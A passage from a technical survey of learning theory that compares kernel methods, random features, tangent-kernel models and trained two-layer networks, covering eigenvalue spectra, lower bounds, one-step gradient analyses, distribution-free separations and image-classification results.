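so that the variances add up to one. This d_eff is again the total variance divided by the largest. For a kernel h(⟨x, x'⟩), where h is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, expanding ⟨x, x'⟩^m produces one term for every product of m coordinates. Wortsman and Loureiro proved that the kernel has a corresponding eigenvalue for each product, equal to

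h^(m)(0) · σ_(i_1) ⋯ σ_(i_m)

up to constant factors. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, showed that the constant factors tend to one when α ≤ 1. With α = 0 the formula returns h^(m)(0)/d^m, the eigenvalue on the sphere.

For α > 0 the eigenvalues of one degree are no longer equal. At d = 100, with h'(0) = h''(0) = 1, the formula gives:

| α | d_eff | Largest linear eigenvalue | Smallest linear eigenvalue | Largest quadratic eigenvalue |
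|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 18.6 | 0.054 | 0.0054 | 0.0029 |
| 0.8 | 8.1 | 0.123 | 0.0031 | 0.0151 |

At α = 0.5 a small gap remains between degree 1 (linear) and degree 2 (quadratic). At α = 0.8 the two degrees overlap, and the kernel favours the strongest quadratic function over every linear function of directions 14 to 100.

Rizzi and colleagues then derived the error of KRR for n = ψd^κ, with κ now measured against d. Earlier work had verified the formula with the effective penalty λ* only for symmetric distributions. They proved that it also holds for these inputs and solved it in the limit. For α < 1, d_eff grows like d^(1−α), and the noise and the signal respond differently.

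The noise error still peaks at whole values of κ, because there are about d^m/m! products of m coordinates and most of them have eigenvalues of order d^(−m), as in the symmetric case. The spread of the eigenvalues lowers the peaks. For the interpolator with the coefficients of e^t, the equations of Rizzi and colleagues give a first peak of 0.27τ² at α = 0, 0.24τ² at α = 0.5 and 0.15τ² at α = 0.8. The valleys between the peaks also become shallower. At κ = 1.5 the noise error falls like d^(−0.5) for α up to 0.5 but only like d^(−0.125) for α = 0.8. When d = 10,000 these factors are 0.01 and 0.32. As α approaches 1, the curve of noise error against κ flattens out.

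The position of the steps depends on how well the target lines up with the strong directions. Rizzi and colleagues let the coefficient of a product of coordinates i_1, …, i_m be proportional to (i_1 ⋯ i_m)^(−ω). If ω < 1/2, most of the target's mean square is in the many weak directions, and KRR learns degree m near n = d^m, as on the sphere. If ω > 1/2, the strong directions dominate, and the step comes at

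n ≈ d^(m(1−α)),

which is d_eff^m up to a constant, as in the spiked model. With α = 0.25, the steps for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are at κ = 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. At d = 100 the quadratic step moves from about 10,000 examples to about 1,000, while the noise peaks stay at whole κ. A drop in the error from learning a new degree therefore no longer has to coincide with a peak.

For α > 1 the variances have a finite sum even with infinitely many directions, so d_eff stays bounded as d grows. Wortsman and Loureiro found that the sorted eigenvalues of the kernel then decay like j^(−α), up to logarithms, the same exponent as the input variances. This is the setting of the classical theory for fixed dimension. As n grows, the noise error of the interpolator now settles at a positive constant, which is tempered overfitting. With a fixed positive penalty, the noise error vanishes. If the target's coefficients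 decay fast enough, the rest of the error falls as a power of n, at the classical rates. If they decay more slowly, KRR still learns each degree abruptly.

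## What trained networks learn that linearised ones cannot

The lower bounds for RF, NT and kernel methods apply to features that do not depend on the labels. They do not cover ordinary training, which uses the labels to adjust the first-layer weights. Training may still do no better, since gradient descent can fail to find a good network even where one exists. The clearest results on whether it does better are for targets that depend on only a few directions of the input.

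### A single neuron

Let the target be one neuron, f(x) = σ(⟨w*, x⟩), with ‖w*‖ = 1 and inputs uniform on the sphere. Gradient descent can learn it by training a single neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩), which has d weights and the same activation as the target. Ghorbani and colleagues quote a theorem of Mei, Bai and Montanari that, under technical conditions on σ, the error is of order (d log d)/n once the sample size n exceeds a constant multiple of d log d. At d = 100, d log d is about 460.

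The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. Write a = ⟨w, x⟩ and b = ⟨w*, x⟩. Half the squared error has the gradient E[(σ(a) − σ(b))σ'(a)x], and the inner product of this gradient with w − w* is

E[(σ(a) − σ(b))(a − b)σ'(a)].

If σ is increasing, σ'(a) and (σ(a) − σ(b))(a − b) are never negative, so a small gradient descent step never moves w away from w*, even though the loss is not convex.

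Now fit the same target with a dot-product kernel and n = d^κ examples. The error cannot fall below E[(P>ℓ f)²], which for a single neuron is the sum of the weights c_k = μ_k²/k! over all k > ℓ. These are the weights that also define the RF kernel. For the two activations used earlier, the remaining error is:

| Examples between | ReLU (mean square 0.50) | ReLU shifted by 0.5 (mean square 0.21) |
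|---|---|---|
| d and d² | 0.091 | 0.075 |
| d² and d³ | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| d³ and d⁴ | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| d⁴ and d⁵ | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Neither activation is a polynomial, so the kernel's error stays positive when the number of examples is any fixed power of d. With more than d² examples, however, the kernel already captures about 98% of the ReLU neuron's mean square. An increasing activation, which makes the neuron easy for gradient descent to learn, also gives μ_1 = E[σ'(G)] > 0, so a kernel can learn the linear part of the neuron from slightly more than d examples.

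### A neuron that random features cannot fit

At about the same time, Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved an exponential lower bound for a similar target. Their inputs are Gaussian and the target is max(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*, 0), where w* has length d³ and |b*| is at most about 6d⁴. The model is a weighted sum of r features, each of which can be any function of Wx for a random matrix W, so the bound also covers deep networks with random weights. If the squared error is at most 1/50, r times the largest coefficient must be at least exp(cd)/(200d⁴) for some constant c > 0.

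The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same direction w and different biases to form a wave similar to a sine. When w has length d, the wave oscillates so quickly that its average squared correlation with any fixed function, taken over all directions of w, is exponentially small. A moderate combination of fixed features therefore cannot fit the wave. If such combinations could fit every neuron in the sum, adding them together would fit the wave too, so they must fail on at least one neuron. Rotational symmetry then extends the failure to every direction of w.

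Ghorbani and colleagues write that the two results differ in that their own theorem fixes the target before the random features are drawn, while Yehudai and Shamir's lets an adversary pick w* with knowledge of the features. The current version of Yehudai and Shamir's paper does not fit this description. The theorem above holds for every w* of length d³, fixed in advance. A second theorem, for features of any form, picks a w* that depends on the distribution of the features but not on the particular draw.

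Neither result implies the other, because they cover different ranges of size and accuracy. Dividing Yehudai and Shamir's target by d³ gives a neuron with a unit weight vector and reduces the permitted error from 1/50 to 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10^(−14) at d = 100. They thus show that an extremely accurate fit needs either a model exponentially large in d or enormous coefficients, although they conjecture that large coefficients would not help. Their result does not rule out a small model with an error of 0.001. Ghorbani and colleagues find a much larger error, but only for models whose size is a fixed power of d.

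### Quadratic targets

For quadratic functions, the errors of all three kinds of model have exact formulas. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) considers Gaussian inputs and a target f(x) = ⟨x, Bx⟩ + b_0, where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. With the activation σ(u) = u² and output weights of one, a network with N neurons computes ⟨x, (Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ)x⟩ + c. For the best constant c, its error is twice the sum of squared entries of B − Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ, so learning f means approximating B by a matrix of rank at most N.

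- The trained network can choose its w_i freely, and the best choice reproduces the N largest eigenvalues of B. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh example at each step, reaches this optimum in the limit of small steps and unlimited data. The loss has other stationary points, but each of them has a downhill direction.
- The NT model adds matrices of the form a_i w_iᵀ + w_i a_iᵀ with w_i fixed at random. It can match B everywhere except on the space perpendicular to all the w_i, which has dimension d − N.
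- The RF model can only reweight the fixed matrices w_i w_iᵀ. When N is proportional to d, the only useful thing that they can form together is a multiple of the identity, which corresponds to the function ‖x‖². On the sphere this function is constant, so there RF learns nothing about a quadratic harmonic.

In the experiment, d was 450 and B was diagonal with entries from an exponential distribution. The formulas give these errors, relative to always predicting the mean:

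| N/d | RF | NT | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated errors agreed closely with the formulas. The NT models and networks each trained on 20 million examples, so this compares what the models can represent and gives little information about the effect of sample size.

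RF does much better if the distribution of its weights suits the target. When the covariance of the w_i is proportional to B, RF's relative error in this example is 1/(1 + 2N/d), which is 0.5 at N = d/2 and about 0.05 at N = 10d. Choosing this covariance requires knowing B, whereas SGD finds the important directions from the data.

The trained network's advantage over NT disappears at N = d, because quadratics are the most favourable case for NT. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the advantage to persist in wider networks for polynomials of higher degree. It is also smaller in their second example, distinguishing two Gaussian distributions with slightly different covariances. At N = d/2 the formulas give an error of 0.62 for NT and 0.54 for the best network, and from N = d onwards both errors are 0.45. They have no proof that SGD finds the best network for this task.

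### One gradient step on the first layer

Even brief training can take a network beyond the limits of a fixed kernel. In 2022, Ba and colleagues and Damian and colleagues separately analysed networks in which the first layer takes a single large gradient step and ridge regression then fits the output weights.

Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and the target is g(⟨u, x⟩) for an unknown unit vector u. If the network's output is close to zero at the start, the step for neuron i is proportional to

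(1/n) Σ_j y_j σ'(⟨w_i, x_j⟩) x_j.

Its expected value has a component along u equal to

μ_1(g)μ_1(σ) + μ_2(g)μ_2(σ)·t + μ_3(g)μ_3(σ)·t²/2 + …,

where the μ_k are Hermite coefficients and t = ⟨u, w_i⟩ is about 1/√d for a random start. The sampling error has a length of about √(d/n). If g has a linear part, the component along u is of order one and stands out once n is well above d. If the lowest degree in g is 2, the component is of order 1/√d, and n has to be well above d². In general, one step needs about d^k examples, where k is the lowest degree present in the target. A dot-product kernel needs d to the power of the highest.

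For the target f(x) = x_1 + (x_1³ − 3x_1)/√6, with d = 100, plain ReLU neurons and clean labels, the expected step has length 0.5 along the first coordinate. With 1,000 examples the sampling error has length 0.33, so the cosine between the step and that coordinate direction is about 0.84, compared with 0.1 for a random weight vector. With 10,000 examples the cosine is 0.98, although a dot-product kernel cannot learn much of a cubic harmonic from that many.

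After a large gradient step, all the weight vectors point mostly along u. Each neuron then depends mainly on one number, ⟨u, x⟩, and if the neurons have different biases, ridge regression can combine them to fit a cubic in that number from few examples. The staircase theorems no longer apply, because they assume weights with no preferred direction. Ba and colleagues showed that a small step improves on the random features but still cannot beat the best linear predictor, while a large one can.

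Damian and colleagues studied polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions of a d-dimensional input. If the quadratic part of the target involves all r directions, a trained network can learn it from about d²r + d·r^p examples, up to constants and logarithms. At d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, this is 21,600 examples, compared with d⁴ = 100 million for a kernel.

One gradient step gains nothing on a target such as x_1³ − 3x_1, whose Hermite expansion has only a degree-3 term. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar limit. Under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least slightly better than random guessing.

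Reusing examples across steps removes much of this difficulty. Two steps on one batch act partly like training on transformed labels such as y². For y = x_1³ − 3x_1, y² is 6 + 18(x_1² − 1) plus terms of degree 4 and 6, so its lowest nonconstant term has degree 2. In 2024, Lee and colleagues proved that SGD with reused batches learns any polynomial of a single direction from d examples, up to a power of log d.

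### Several hidden coordinates

When the target depends on several directions, the order in which training can find them also matters. Two such targets are x_1x_2x_3 and the earlier example x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, for inputs whose coordinates are independently +1 or −1. Any method that is linear in fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either target, if it has to work for every choice of the three coordinates.

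A two-layer network trained by SGD outside the lazy regime can learn the sum x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d. Only x_1 correlates with the labels by itself, so the neurons respond to it first. The term x_1x_2 then adds a component along x_2 to the gradient, and once the neurons respond to x_2 as well, the cubic term does the same for x_3. Training on the product x_1x_2x_3 alone has no such sequence, because no single coordinate or pair correlates with the labels.

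The "leap" of a target is the largest number of new coordinates that training must find at once. It is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjectured that SGD takes time of order d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithms. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (2024), linear functions take nearly linear time in d, while noisy products of P coordinates are thought to take about d^P. On such products, a trained network therefore has little or no advantage over a kernel.

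### Separations for every input distribution

Each of these separations assumes a specific input distribution, on a sphere, a Gaussian or on a cube. The proofs depend on the symmetry of these distributions, which makes every direction equally likely. This raises the question of whether trained networks keep their advantage if they have to succeed on every input distribution.

Dimension complexity is the usual measure of what fixed features can do in classification. For a class of functions with values ±1, it is the smallest p for which some feature map φ into ℝᵖ lets every function h in the class be written as h(x) = sign⟨b, φ(x)⟩ at every input x, where b depends on h but φ does not. A linear method with these features can learn the class under any distribution from a number of samples that grows with p.

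*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* gave some reason to expect that trained networks would lose their advantage over random features. It proves that if mini-batch SGD learns a class under every distribution, then with high probability a combination of polynomially many random features can approximate the target. The result uses an average-case version of dimension complexity, which can be far smaller than the ordinary one, so it does not settle whether the ordinary one must also be small.

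Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed two open problems in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* at the Conference on Learning Theory. The first is whether learnability by statistical-query algorithms under every distribution implies low dimension complexity. These algorithms never see single examples, but choose functions of the input and label and receive their averages with limited error. The second is whether a linear model can learn everything that gradient descent on a "benign" neural network learns under every distribution.

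Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026) shows that the answer to the first question is no. Each input consists of m blocks, each with m² binary variables. Each function in the class has one condition per block, requiring certain variables in that block to have certain values, and equals +1 if at least one condition holds. A 2010 theorem of Razborov and Sherstov implies that the class has dimension complexity at least 2^(cm) for a constant c > 0. Patel's algorithm needs only 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

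Unless one label is noticeably more common than the other, the function is +1 on nearly half of the inputs, so at least one of the m conditions holds with probability at least 1/(3m). Predicting +1 exactly when that condition holds is never wrong on inputs labelled −1 and has accuracy at least 1/2 + 1/(5m). The algorithm uses a known method to find a rule almost as good from the variables of a single block, then uses boosting to combine many such weak rules into a strong one.

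*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) shows that for every ε below 1/4 and every large enough time budget R, there is a class that a two-layer ReLU network learns to expected error ε within time R, under every input distribution. The dimension complexity of this class is at least R^(c·(log R)^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any fixed power of R.

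The network has a separate group of neurons for each block. Each neuron receives the m² variables of its block and their negations, so that exactly m² of its 2m² inputs equal one. Training takes one step on the hidden layer and then runs SGD on the output weights. The hidden-layer step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and it adds random noise to the biases while computing the gradient. It works as follows:

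1. Because of the noise, a few neurons are active on only a handful of the training examples, all labelled +1.
2. The step adds one to such a neuron's weight on every input that equals one in at least one of these examples. The other weights stay the same.
3. On a new example, the neuron then effectively counts the inputs that equal one now but were zero in all of those training examples.
4. If the training examples all satisfied the block's condition, the count includes every input that would violate it. Neurons with different biases can then be combined to test whether the condition holds.

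These features adapt to which examples are likely under the distribution, which a fixed feature map cannot do. Neurons that are active on exactly the right examples are rare, so the network must be very wide. Balancing this width against the difficulty of the final test gives a total running time of exp(C·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)) for some constant C.

The separation is asymptotic. If all the unspecified constants were one, m^(2/3)·log² m would fall below m only for m above 24 million, which corresponds to inputs with about 10^22 variables. The comparison is also uneven, because the network may make errors on a fraction ε of inputs, while dimension complexity requires fixed features that represent every function exactly. Allowing errors can greatly reduce the dimension needed. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives a family of problems where an exact linear representation needs a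 number of dimensions exponential in d, but one that tolerates some errors needs only 2d + 1.

Barzilai regards the open problem as resolved, but leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve the same. The block structure also gives the network information about the class in advance. *VALG* (2026), a paper about an AI system for learning theory research, poses a stricter version of the question, for SGD on a fully connected ReLU network without blocks. In August the system made three attempts at this version, which an AI grader scored between 2.25 and 5.25 out of 10 for progress.

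### Comparisons on images

On real data, the gap between trained and linearised networks depends strongly on the architecture. In 2019, Arora and colleagues computed the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and used it to classify 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The corresponding finite network, trained in the ordinary way without batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations), was about six percentage points more accurate. In the 2020 experiments with randomised image frequencies, the gap on the original photographs was about ten points.

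The kernel often does as well as a trained fully connected network, or better. Lee and colleagues reported in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) that infinite-width kernels outperformed finite-width fully connected networks but did worse than convolutional ones. Misiakiewicz and Montanari also cite experiments in which the linear theory matched networks trained by SGD.

The proofs compare networks with dot-product kernels, which are the kernels of fully connected networks. On ordinary images, there is little or no gap between fully connected networks and these kernels, as the spiked-covariates theory suggests. The measured gaps are larger for convolutional networks, which the theory of dot-product kernels does not cover.
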